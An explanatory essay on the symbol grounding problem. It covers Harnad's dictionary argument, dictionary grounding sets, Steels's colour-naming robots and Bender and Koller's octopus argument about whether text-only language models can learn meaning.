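# Symbol grounding and whether training on text alone can produce meaning

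## Form, meaning and how a language model learns from text

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols a machine manipulates could be about anything in the world, when all their meaning seems to come from the people who read them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in 1990, with the rule-following AI programs of the time in mind. Language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it, have revived the problem. A model trained only on text can write sensibly about dogs or rainstorms, but people disagree about whether its words are about those things. The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system cannot learn meaning if it learns only from the observable form of language. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argued in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language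 models already meet the conditions for having internal states that are about the world.

Some of this disagreement is about the facts and some of it comes from the word "meaning", which covers several different things.

### One note on a fridge

Suppose Ana opens the fridge, smells the milk and leaves a note for her flatmate Ben: "The milk is sour."

The form of the note is what someone could record without knowing any English, which is a sequence of seventeen characters, counting the spaces and the full stop. Bender and Koller count any observable realisation of language as form, including ink on paper, bytes in a phone and the movements of a speaker's mouth.

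Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing in the world it is about. In Ana's note, "the milk" refers to the milk in that fridge. The note's seventeen characters don't determine this by themselves, since the same characters on a fridge next door would refer to different milk.

Content is what an internal state represents. Something in Ana's head represents the milk as sour. That state is correct if the milk is sour and incorrect if the milk is fine and the smell came from an old cheese. The possibility of error separates content from mere correlation. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it can't misrepresent fire.

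Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about. Ana may want Ben to keep the milk out of his coffee, or to notice that it was his turn to shop. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs of an expression *e* and an intent *i* that the expression can evoke. They place conventional meaning between expression and intent, and define it as whatever stays constant across all the contexts in which people use the expression. Ben first works out the conventional meaning from the characters (some milk has gone sour), then uses what he knows about Ana and the shopping to work out her intent.

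On the same definition, understanding is recovering *i* from *e*. Many people take the word to imply more, such as some kind of awareness. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave understanding out of their argument, and in a later blog post they stress that a system can have states with content without having a mind or being conscious. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and on the usual account they represent edges, sometimes wrongly, but nobody thinks the cells understand anything. So a language model's internal states could be about something even if the model doesn't understand.

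### Intrinsic and borrowed meaning

People can read meaning into a shape that has none of its own. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At a picnic, some ants happen to leave a track in the sand that looks like the English sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with exactly those words. Luke's message is false because Gödel proved this, and it can only be false in that way if it is about Peano. The ants' track is not false, because it isn't about Peano or anyone else, although an English reader could take it to be.

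Luke's message has intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on an outside interpreter assigning it one. It would mean the same thing even if nobody opened it. The track in the sand has only borrowed meaning, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call "extrinsic", because without a reader it is only a shape.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a sentence gets its meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces it. They count that meaning as intrinsic because it doesn't depend on how a bystander reads the sentence. "Intrinsic" here doesn't imply that the meaning has no source, or that it is a physical property of the marks.

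If a language model prints the sentence about Peano, is it in Luke's position or the ants'? We can't tell from the sentence alone, because Luke's words and the ants' track match character for character. Any difference must lie in how the sentence was produced, which for a language model means how it works and how it was trained.

### How a text-only model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the result.

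Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, but words in other languages often break into smaller pieces. The German word *Trägheit* ("inertia"), for example, becomes three tokens. Each token has an index number, which the model replaces with a vector, a list of, say, 768 or 1,024 numbers called an embedding. The layers of a neural network then combine and transform these vectors, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens.

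Pre-training, the first stage, sets those parameters. The model predicts the next token of some existing text, and the training algorithm computes a penalty for the prediction. The standard penalty is $-\ln p$, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. In the example above, the penalty is $-\ln 0.44 \approx 0.82$ if the next token is "all" and about 2.53 if it is "that". The algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the penalty smaller, and repeats this across the whole body of text. A text-only model is trained only on strings of text, with no images, sound or action.

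The penalty depends only on the string and the model's own probabilities, not on whether a sentence is true or what it is about. But a model has to learn a lot to predict well. To complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", it helps to have learned that all three are flowers. Jurafsky and Martin give similar examples for arithmetic and for the author of *A Room of One's Own*. In another of their examples, a model may learn to expect "he" after "The professor said that". Pre-training rewards matching what people write, which often but not always matches how things are.

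A pre-trained model continues text and does not reliably answer requests. An early GPT model, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, produced "The small dog crossed the road." Developers therefore add post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. The first, instruction tuning, trains the model on instructions paired with responses, applying the same next-token objective to the responses. The second, preference alignment, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the one that people (or another model) preferred more probable and the other less probable. The third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and rewards the model for correct answers.

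The last two stages add a judgement or a check that goes beyond matching the next token of a document. A person who compares two answers may prefer one because it is true, so facts can influence the parameters in a way they cannot during pre-training. This influence is unreliable. In one of the preference pairs that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a real data set, the preferred answer includes the false claim that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies".

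### The distributional hypothesis

The idea that patterns in text carry information about meaning is much older than language models. In the 1950s several linguists, including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar surroundings. *Oculist* and *eye-doctor*, for example, both tend to appear near *eye* and *examined*. This is the distributional hypothesis, which textbooks usually introduce with Firth's line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". But as Brunila and LaViolette point out in *What company do words keep?*, Harris and Firth had quite different theories. Harris's covers only relations among linguistic forms, while Firth's also includes the wider context in which people speak. Text-only training resembles Harris's version more closely.

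A small calculation shows how the idea works. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, count how often certain words occur near each other in Wikipedia, where "near" could mean within four words on either side. Here are their counts for four words and three neighbours:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
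| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector with three entries. One way to compare two rows is to multiply them entry by entry and add up the results (the dot product), but this favours common words. The dot product of *cherry* and *strawberry* is 26,520, while that of *cherry* and *information* is 40,716, simply because *information* has such large counts. The usual remedy is to divide by the lengths of both vectors, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

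$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

With counts like these the cosine runs from 0, for words that share no neighbours, to 1, for words whose neighbours occur in the same proportions. Jurafsky and Martin get 0.018 for *cherry* and *information* and 0.996 for *digital* and *information*. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

| | strawberry | digital | information |
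|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 0.9998 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| strawberry | | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| digital | | | 0.996 |

The two fruits end up together, and so do the two computing words. Both sides of the grounding dispute can draw support from this table. Replacing all seven words with arbitrary labels would leave every cosine the same, so nothing in the arithmetic ties the first row to cherries. But the counts came out this way because people put cherries in pies and write about it.

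A language model learns its vectors through prediction instead of keeping a table like this, and the vector for a word changes with the sentence around it. But the two approaches are related. Jurafsky and Martin point out that word2vec, an earlier program that learned word vectors by predicting which words occur near each other, in effect optimises a function of a count table.

Nobody can read a large model's vectors column by column, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that a probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Researchers therefore also use interventions, in which they change some of those activations and see whether the output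 changes as predicted.

### Five senses of "grounding"

"Grounding" has the same trouble as "meaning". Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five uses of it:

- Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing it is about. The word "Paris" has such a connection to the city, and so does a map of Paris.
- Sensorimotor grounding links a word or concept to representations of perception and movement in the same system, as when "football" is tied to the feel of kicking and the sight of a pitch.
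- Relational grounding links words to other words. Someone who learns that bachelors are unmarried males has grounded "bachelor" in this sense.
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing. One person asks for the box, there are two boxes, and the other replies "Which one?"
- Epistemic grounding ties language to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, searched a base of rules about blood infections to suggest a diagnosis.

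The dispute about language models is mainly about referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the other four kinds of grounding they distinguish each connect one representation to another, which leaves this connection unexplained. If a system links "dog" to a stored image of a dog, we still need to explain what makes the image represent dogs. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license.

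Someone who thinks meaning consists of relations among concepts will not accept this elimination so quickly. Bender and Koller define meaning through communicative intent, which belongs with the fourth sense. But they add that such intents are about something outside language, so their argument also depends on reference.

Many current models are not text-only. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in their post that these models take images as well as text, and that post-training on human feedback has become more central to what they can do. Bender and Koller's thesis covers only systems trained solely to predict strings, so it does not directly apply to a chatbot that has also learned from pictures or people's ratings. Some systems are still text-only, such as GPT-3 after pre-training. The question of whether text alone could in principle be enough to produce meaning also remains when the training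 is mixed. If a model with mixed training has internal states that are about uranium, we would still want to know whether the text alone could have produced them or whether the images or ratings were needed.

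## The symbol grounding problem: Harnad's dictionary argument

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment, the Chinese room. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room and carrying out by hand a computer program that holds conversations in Chinese. Chinese characters come in, Searle follows rules that mention only their shapes, and other characters go out. The replies are so good that people outside cannot tell them from a native speaker's. Searle still understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program does nothing that Searle isn't doing, so Searle concluded that running the program can't be enough for understanding. (Any language unknown to the person in the room would do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the choice of Chinese, with its 1.3 billion native speakers, as a Western bias.)

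### The argument

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) took up Searle's Chinese room argument and asked how the characters could get their meaning. Suppose you want to learn Chinese and have only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters you look up leads only to more characters. Harnad thought this would be difficult but perhaps possible, because scholars have deciphered ancient scripts with little more to go on. But those scholars already had a first language and knew a lot about the world. In the harder version, you have to learn Chinese as your first language from the dictionary alone. Harnad thought this was impossible, and that a program working purely with symbols faces much the same task.

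"Symbol" has a narrow sense here. Symbols have arbitrary shapes, explicit rules combine and rearrange them by shape alone, and people can interpret the whole system consistently. A program that solves equations is an example. With that in mind, the argument goes like this:

1. A purely symbolic program has only symbols and rules for manipulating them by their shapes.
2. So the program can link a symbol only to other symbols.
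3. Links to other symbols give a symbol meaning only if some of those others already have meaning.
4. Nothing in the program gives any of them a meaning to start with.
5. So any meaning that its symbols have is borrowed from the people who interpret them.
6. The meanings of our own thoughts are not borrowed in this way.
7. So human thought can't consist only of manipulating symbols, and some of our symbols must connect to something that isn't a symbol.

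Defenders of symbolic AI usually replied that symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. People who think a concept's meaning is its place in a network of concepts would instead reject the third premise.

The conclusion doesn't mention the senses. Harnad proposed sensory grounding separately, as "one possible candidate for a solution".

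### Horses, stripes and zebras

This candidate solution builds symbols on two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. Iconic representations are internal copies of the patterns objects produce on the sense organs, such as the shapes horses cast on the retina. A person can compare these copies to tell two horses apart or judge how alike they are. But the copies vary endlessly and blend into those of mules and donkeys, so they aren't enough to recognise something as a horse. Recognition requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things people could confuse with them.

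Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features. It receives sensory patterns and feedback about their correct names, and adjusts its connections until it names horses reliably. The name "horse" is then causally connected to horses through the light they reflect, the eye and whatever the network has learned.

In Harnad's account, neither kind of representation means anything by itself. An iconic representation of a horse is like a camera image, which doesn't mean anything, and a system that only names horses can't state anything about them. Meaning arises when names are combined into descriptions. A child who has learned to recognise horses and stripes, and is then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two words, and Harnad thought the rest of a language could be grounded in the same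 way.

### How many words does a learner need?

If definitions can do this much, a person may need to learn only a few words through the senses. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, worked out how few in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) by treating dictionaries as graphs. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from every word in a definition to the word it defines. They left out grammatical words such as "not" and "from".

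Let *U* be the set of words a learner already knows. A word is definable from *U* if every word in its definition either belongs to *U* or is itself definable from *U*. *U* is a grounding set if every other word in the dictionary is definable from it.

Here is a dictionary of seven words:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| hot | not cold |
| cold | not hot |
| rain | cold water from above |
| water | what is in rain |
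| ice | water when cold |
| steam | water when hot |
| hail | rain that is ice |

No definition uses "steam" or "hail", so we can remove both. With "hail" gone, no remaining definition uses "ice", so we can remove it too. This leaves "hot", "cold", "rain" and "water", which Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues would call the kernel of the dictionary.

The kernel contains two loops. "Hot" and "cold" are each defined using the other, and so are "rain" and "water". A learner who knows neither word in a loop can't learn either one from the dictionary, so the learner needs at least one word from each loop. Two words are also enough. Someone who knows "cold" and "water" can work out "hot", "rain" and "ice" directly, then "steam" from "hot" and "water", and "hail" from "rain" and "ice". "Cold" and "rain", "hot" and "water", or "hot" and "rain" would also work, so this dictionary has four smallest grounding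 sets.

The same reasoning works for any dictionary that defines all its words. If you start at any word, move to a word in its definition, and keep going, you eventually return to a word you have already visited, because the dictionary is finite. So there is always at least one loop. A set of known words is a grounding set exactly when it includes at least one word from every loop. If it has no word from some loop, the learner can't learn any word in that loop without first learning another word in it. When every loop contains a known word, the unknown words form no loops among themselves, so at least one of them has a definition that uses only known words. The learner can learn that word, then repeat the step until no unknown words are left.

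Finding the smallest such set is very hard for a large graph. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues managed it for two dictionaries for learners of English, and got close for two larger ones:

| | Cambridge | Longman | Merriam-Webster | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings analysed | 25,132 | 31,026 | 91,388 | 85,195 |
| Kernel | 2,241 | 2,326 | 10,955 | 9,802 |
| Smallest grounding set found | 373 | 452 | 1,396 | 1,094 |
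| Share of meanings analysed | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

The publishers of the two learners' dictionaries aimed to define everything with about 2,000 common words, but the true minimum is less than a quarter of that number. As in the toy example, each dictionary has very many smallest sets.

These figures depend on heavy simplifications. The analysis kept only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech, and it ignored word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would count as the same definition. It also assumed that someone who knows every word in a definition learns the word it defines. So a few hundred words might be enough in principle, but nobody has shown that a person could learn English this way.

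The result also doesn't show how a learner gets the first few hundred words, because the graph would look the same whatever the source of their meanings. Many of these words are less concrete than we might expect if people learned them by looking at and handling things. The kernel contains a large core of words whose definitions depend only on one another, and in all four dictionaries more than half of the grounding set comes from this core. Core words are on average no more concrete than words outside the kernel, and those in the grounding sets are less concrete than core words chosen at random. People do learn core words earlier than most other words, which fits the idea that they are basic in some way. These findings don't refute sensory grounding, since children presumably learn far more words directly than the minimum, and there are many possible grounding sets.

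### Getting more from a few grounded words

Texts contain many relations between words besides definitions. *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines a detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. The encyclopaedia would be nearly useless by itself, but one short text in both Linear A and English would make all of it readable.

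Louwerse (2026), in *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics*, measured an effect of this kind. He took 15 strongly positive words, such as "happiness", and 15 strongly negative ones, such as "maggot", and used word vectors learned from text. The vectors put words with similar uses close together but don't show which group is positive, so the uncertainty about each word starts at one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Louwerse then revealed the labels of two randomly chosen words and gave every other word the label of its nearest revealed neighbour. The average uncertainty across the 30 words fell to 0.674 bits. Revealing two labels without using the vectors would have left about 0.93 bits.

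The 30 words were extreme cases, and good versus bad is a small part of what a word means. "Grounding" a word also meant only giving the program a label based on human ratings, without any perception. Still, the vectors held a lot of structure, and a little outside information was enough to orient it. A learner with such vectors might therefore need fewer grounded words than the dictionary figures suggest, though it would still need some.

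### Does the argument apply to vectors?

In 1990 Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, because their connections don't break down and recombine according to a formal syntax. Taken literally, then, the first premise doesn't cover a language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that a model's vector for "dog" isn't arbitrary like the shape of the word, since it depends on how people use the word. They still think a version of the problem remains, because a text-only model seems to relate its vectors only to other vectors.

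Harnad replied in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), that vector algebra is also symbol manipulation. A computer does it by following rules for numerals, and the rules don't depend on what the numerals stand for. Someone with enough time and paper could do all of a language model's arithmetic in Searle's room.

This reply may also count against Harnad's own proposal, because the kind of network he wants to do the grounding, one that recognises horses through a robot's camera, also does arithmetic on numbers. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) instead draws the line between chatbots and robots. Searle could take the place of a chatbot by carrying out its program, but he could not take the place of a robot, because following rules cannot replace its cameras and limbs. On this view, what a system is connected to matters much more than whether it computes with symbols or vectors.

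So the first premise needs rewording for language models to the claim that a text-only model receives only text, whatever it does with that text afterwards. This is true by definition, so the argument now depends mainly on the third and fourth premises. A large body of text contains much more than definitions, and its patterns partly reflect how things are in the world. To examine whether a system could get meaning from those patterns, Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that learns English by listening in on a cable.

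### Does a sensory link only add another representation?

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that sensorimotor grounding only ties one representation to another, and they apply this objection to Harnad's solution in particular. Someone could reply that a sensory representation of a horse resembles a horse. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the resemblance would then provide the grounding, rather than the link between the word and the sensory representation.

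This is a good objection to the idea that adding pictures to a system is enough. It is less effective against Harnad, who already held that an iconic representation means nothing alone. *Vector Grounding?* treats grounding as a connection between words and their referents, which a person has directly for "apples" if they can recognise and handle apples. Harnad's account also allows for error, which correlation alone does not. A learner who calls a mule a horse gets corrected, so the learner's categories can fail to meet a standard.

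But if a causal connection and correction are what matter, they may not have to come through eyes and hands. Coelho Mollo and Millière think human feedback in post-training can play a similar role for a language model.

### Robots that invent words

Steels (2008) argued in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* that robots had already met Harnad's challenge. Steels set a strict condition for success, which was that the meanings could not come from humans. Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid, but its programmers had worked out for it what "big" and "pyramid" apply to. Later robots learned such things from examples, but people still chose the examples and supplied the words. Steels thought the meanings came from humans in both cases.

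Steels's team therefore had robots make up their own words for colours. In each round, two robots stand at a table of colour samples. The speaker picks a sample and looks for a colour category that fits it and none of the others, and creates one if none does. It then says its word for the category, or makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado", if it has none. The hearer points to the sample that fits its own category for the word, and the round succeeds if the speaker chose that sample. After a success, the robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used. In a population of 20 agents, the words and categories converged until almost every round succeeded.

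This is good evidence that machines can connect words to things they perceive without a human supplying the vocabulary. Humans still wrote the rules of the game, including what counts as success. The experiment also covers only part of what Harnad asked for. Colour words are like "horse" and "stripes" in the zebra example, and Steels set aside words like "serendipity", which no perceptual test could settle. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the roboticist Cangelosi thought the step from names for perceived things to relations among symbols still needed the most research.

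Steels's condition also seems too strict when we apply it to people. A child who learns "red" from her parents didn't invent the word or choose the examples, but she can still use it to refer to red things. If the condition is too strict, the fact that a language model's words come from people doesn't by itself show that they lack reference.

### Cheating or circumventing

Harnad now accepts that language models can do astonishing things and that nobody fully understands how. But he denies that they understand what they write, because they have no sensorimotor grounding and because it doesn't feel like anything for them to mean something. The second reason concerns consciousness, which is a separate matter from grounding.

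Harnad's December 2025 post, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, develops the first reason by distinguishing direct from indirect grounding. A learner grounds a word directly by learning its category through trial and error with the things themselves, and indirectly through definitions and descriptions made of words the learner has already grounded. A text-only model has no directly grounded words, so it can't ground others indirectly. It can still explain zebras to a person who has never seen one, because only the learner needs to have grounded the words in the explanation. Harnad calls the models' success at conversation "cheating", because they rely on an enormous amount of text written by people whose words are grounded.

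A correspondent had earlier suggested to Harnad that models are grounded indirectly through other people's experience, as blind people learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad replied that blind people ground what they hear in their own experience, which gives them enough words to build on. This is a real difference between a blind person and a text-only model, but it shows that the model lacks grounding only if grounding has to be sensorimotor. Harnad defines direct grounding as the ability to recognise and handle things, so no discovery about a text-only model's internal states could count against his conclusion. He had proposed sensory grounding as a candidate solution in 1990, but in the 2025 post he treats it as the only way to acquire grounding.

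Harnad's post responded to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025), which argues that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it. On this view, people have already connected words to the world by perceiving things, acting on them and holding one another to account for what they claim, and their writing reflects those connections. A model learns the patterns in that writing, and human readers interpret its output as claims about the world.

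They set this out with some mathematics. For a person in situation *h*, let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the set of propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable content, and let $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ be the set that people would read off the model's output. The model succeeds when

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

and otherwise it hallucinates. In their diagram, an arrow for experience connects people directly to the world, and the model's route has no such arrow.

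The diagram shows their view clearly but doesn't prove it, because they drew the model's route without the arrow. Their definition of hallucination also has little to do with being out of touch with the world. In one of their examples, a customer service chatbot for the payments company Klarna correctly answers a question about Python, and they count it as a failure because the company's documents don't cover Python.

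Floridi and colleagues' treatment of Paris is harder to defend. They allow that a person who has never been there can still be connected to the city through reliable documents and other people's testimony. But a causal chain also runs from Paris through those documents to a language model. They reply that the model's connection is derivative, since other people did the work of establishing it, but the same is true of someone who has only read about Paris. That person differs from the model in having other experiences and being answerable for what they claim, so the argument has to rest on those differences and not on the model's lack of a direct connection to Paris.

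Harnad agrees that the models depend on text that people have grounded and have no grounding of their own. He objects to the word "circumvent" because he thinks the models haven't got around the symbol grounding problem. He also thinks the experience arrow captures too little, because grounding requires the ability to do things with what words refer to, not just to receive input and name it.

They differ more over robots. Harnad thinks a robot that could do everything a person can do, with words and with things, would be grounded, and that we could find out by testing it. Floridi and colleagues think current robots are still not grounded because they process digital representations of sensor data and don't experience the world. They leave open whether a much better robot could ever be grounded. But human eyes also turn light into signals that the brain processes, so Floridi and colleagues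 need to explain why signals from a retina give access to the world while signals from a camera are only more representations. They appeal to experience, but we might not be able to tell from a robot's behaviour whether it has any.

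## The octopus argument: can meaning be learned from form alone?

When the language models BERT and GPT-2 came out in 2018 and 2019, researchers and journalists often wrote that such systems "understand" or "comprehend" text. Bender and Koller thought these descriptions confused form with meaning. After a long argument on Twitter, they set out their case in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however large it is and however much text it receives. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the field as "deeply divided" over whether language models understand language.

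### What the learner would have to find

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as using its conventional meaning to recover the speaker's intent. So besides the relation $M \subseteq E \times I$ between expressions and intents, they describe a second relation, $C \subseteq E \times S$, which a language such as English supplies and which pairs expressions *e* with their conventional meanings *s*. They leave open exactly what a conventional meaning is, but they require it to have an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true in a model of the world. Both relations therefore connect language to something outside it.

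Knowing *C* isn't enough to find the intent. In one of Bender and Koller's examples, a photographer asks someone "to do a Napoleon" for the camera. "Napoleon" conventionally refers to an emperor, so the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat. An intent can also concern something abstract, such as a bank account, or a situation the speaker has only imagined. Bender and Koller argue that text alone carries too little information for a learner to find either *M* or *C*.

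### Small talk, a catapult and a bear

In their main illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and gradually learns to predict B's replies. It has never seen the things A and B talk about, so it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

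At first A only wants to chat about her day. Bender and Koller think O could manage this, because small talk is mainly social and the replies only need to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B's attempt went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't build the catapult even if it had the materials. But it may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails. B often replied to those with "Cool idea, great job!", so O may send the same reply. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes that the sender has read her instructions and means to praise them. The episode is meant to show that a reply can make sense to the recipient even if the sender meant nothing by it.

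Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. To help her, O would have to connect the words to real sticks and a real bear and think of something new. Bender and Koller say that O fails here, and that A would discover the deception if she survived.

### Code without outputs and photos without captions

The octopus has to do several things at once, including reasoning and inventing. Bender and Koller add two narrower tests that isolate the learning of meaning.

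Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never receives a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. Someone then gives it a program and asks for the output.

In the other test, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing linking the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?"

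Bender and Koller readily admit that both tests are unfair. Their point is that the tests are unfair because the training data left out one side of the relation. Researchers have since tried both kinds of task, training models on programs and matching text to images without paired examples.

### The argument in steps

The argument behind the stories goes roughly like this:

1. A language model's training data contain only form.
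2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone carries too little information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.
5. To keep giving good replies about new situations in the world, a speaker has to know what the words mean.
6. So a language model will sooner or later give itself away.

The argument contains two claims. The meaning claim (step 4) is that O lacks meaning, which could be true even if O fooled A forever. The performance claim (step 6) is that O would eventually fail in conversation. Searle's Chinese room concerns only the meaning claim, since Searle stipulates that the room's replies are perfect. Bender and Koller think a learner with access only to strings would never learn to reply perfectly.

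People who cite the argument often confuse it with findings about the faults of particular models. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) describes a paper that cited the argument to motivate a new way of regularising language models, a change to how they are trained. If Bender and Koller are right, no such change could help a model learn meaning, because it would still be learning from form alone.

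### Is text only form?

Bender and Koller discuss a difficult case for step 1, which looks true by definition. The Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which programmers write to check their work. For example, `assertEquals(square(7), 49)` checks that the function `square` returns 49 for the input 7. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests. They add that the developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests, and that the learner would then have "partial grounding in addition to the form".

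In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), Julian Michael replies that the developer wouldn't have to do anything special. Once a model has read `assertEquals(square(7),` the best way to predict what comes next is to work out what `square` does to 7. Ordinary code also contains subtler clues. For instance, programmers nearly always pick out list items using whole numbers within the list's length, which gives a clue to how those numbers behave when the program runs.

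I think this is a serious problem for the general principle. A file with unit tests is a string of characters like any other. If it counts as pure form, form can carry information about the meaning of Java, and step 3 is false for Java. If it counts as more than form, step 1 is false for any model trained on GitHub.

The problem is less serious for coconuts than for Java programs, because a text can describe a coconut but can't contain one. A programmer can type a Java program's output, so the program and its output can appear in the same file.

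### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

Stephen Downes objects that the octopus argument begs the question. If meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, and the model is given only language, the conclusion may seem to follow immediately.

But the conclusion doesn't follow without step 3. A seismologist can learn a lot about earthquakes from the lines drawn by a recording needle, even though the earthquakes themselves aren't on the paper. Under this definition, intents aren't in the training data, but someone still has to show that a learner can't infer them from that data.

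*The Singleton Fallacy* (Sahlgren and Carlsson, 2021) raises a different problem with the definition, using the example of a chatbot that books restaurant tables. Its programmers have given it a plan and a short list of intents, and it matches each reply it receives to one of those intents. If understanding is getting from an expression to an intent, this chatbot seems to understand language better than a language model that does almost as well as people on reading comprehension, a conclusion Sahlgren and Carlsson consider absurd.

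Sahlgren and Carlsson conclude that "understanding" covers several abilities. If a person carrying a heavy box looks at you and calls out "door!", you might be able to use the word in a sentence, point at the door, realise that the person wants help, or open the door. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. Sahlgren and Carlsson think a text-only model can have knowledge of how words relate to one another, and they see no theoretical reason to deny that this is a real kind of understanding, though they agree that such a model couldn't recognise a bear.

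Bender and Koller say that they chose the most general definition of meaning they could, and that any definition which leaves out the link to something outside language ignores a core function of language. They also accept that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning. So the disagreement is partly about whether to call this reflection understanding, and partly about how much of that meaning a learner could reconstruct from it.

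### Can a learner infer what it never observes?

We can write O's problem in a simplified form. A speaker has an intent *i* with some probability, and then chooses an expression *e* that suits it. So the probability of *e* turning up on the cable is

$$P(e) = \sum_i P(i)\,P(e \mid i)$$

O can estimate the left side very accurately by listening for long enough, but different combinations on the right give the same total. For example, the sum doesn't change if O's theory swaps every intent about coconuts with a matching intent about mangoes in both factors. This supports step 3, because the messages can't determine the relation if O starts with no expectations about what people want to talk about.

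O could still learn something about the right side. Michael points out that statisticians often recover variables they never observe, for example with hidden Markov models. Suppose a diary records only whether someone took an umbrella or sunglasses each day. A program that assumes two hidden kinds of day, each tending to last for a while, might correctly sort most of the diary into wet and dry spells. It would need only one extra fact to identify which kind was wet. But the program relies on a strong assumption about how the data arose.

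Michael then gives the octopus a similar advantage. O has worked out where every colour word lies on three scales (light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out) without knowing what any of the words means. O swims to the surface, and A shows it examples of both ends of each scale. O can now use "lavender" correctly, although A never showed it anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word's meaning "partly underwater, and partly on land".

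In the online discussion of the paper, which Michael quotes, Bender accepted that a "toe hold" combined with the patterns in language could in principle take a learner a long way. Louwerse's experiment with positive and negative words is a small empirical example of this. Bender's concession leaves the claim that some part of meaning, perhaps a small part, has to come from somewhere other than form, which is much weaker than the claim in Bender and Koller's abstract. Michael thinks that part could be so small that unit tests, or the general assumptions built into any learning system, might supply it.

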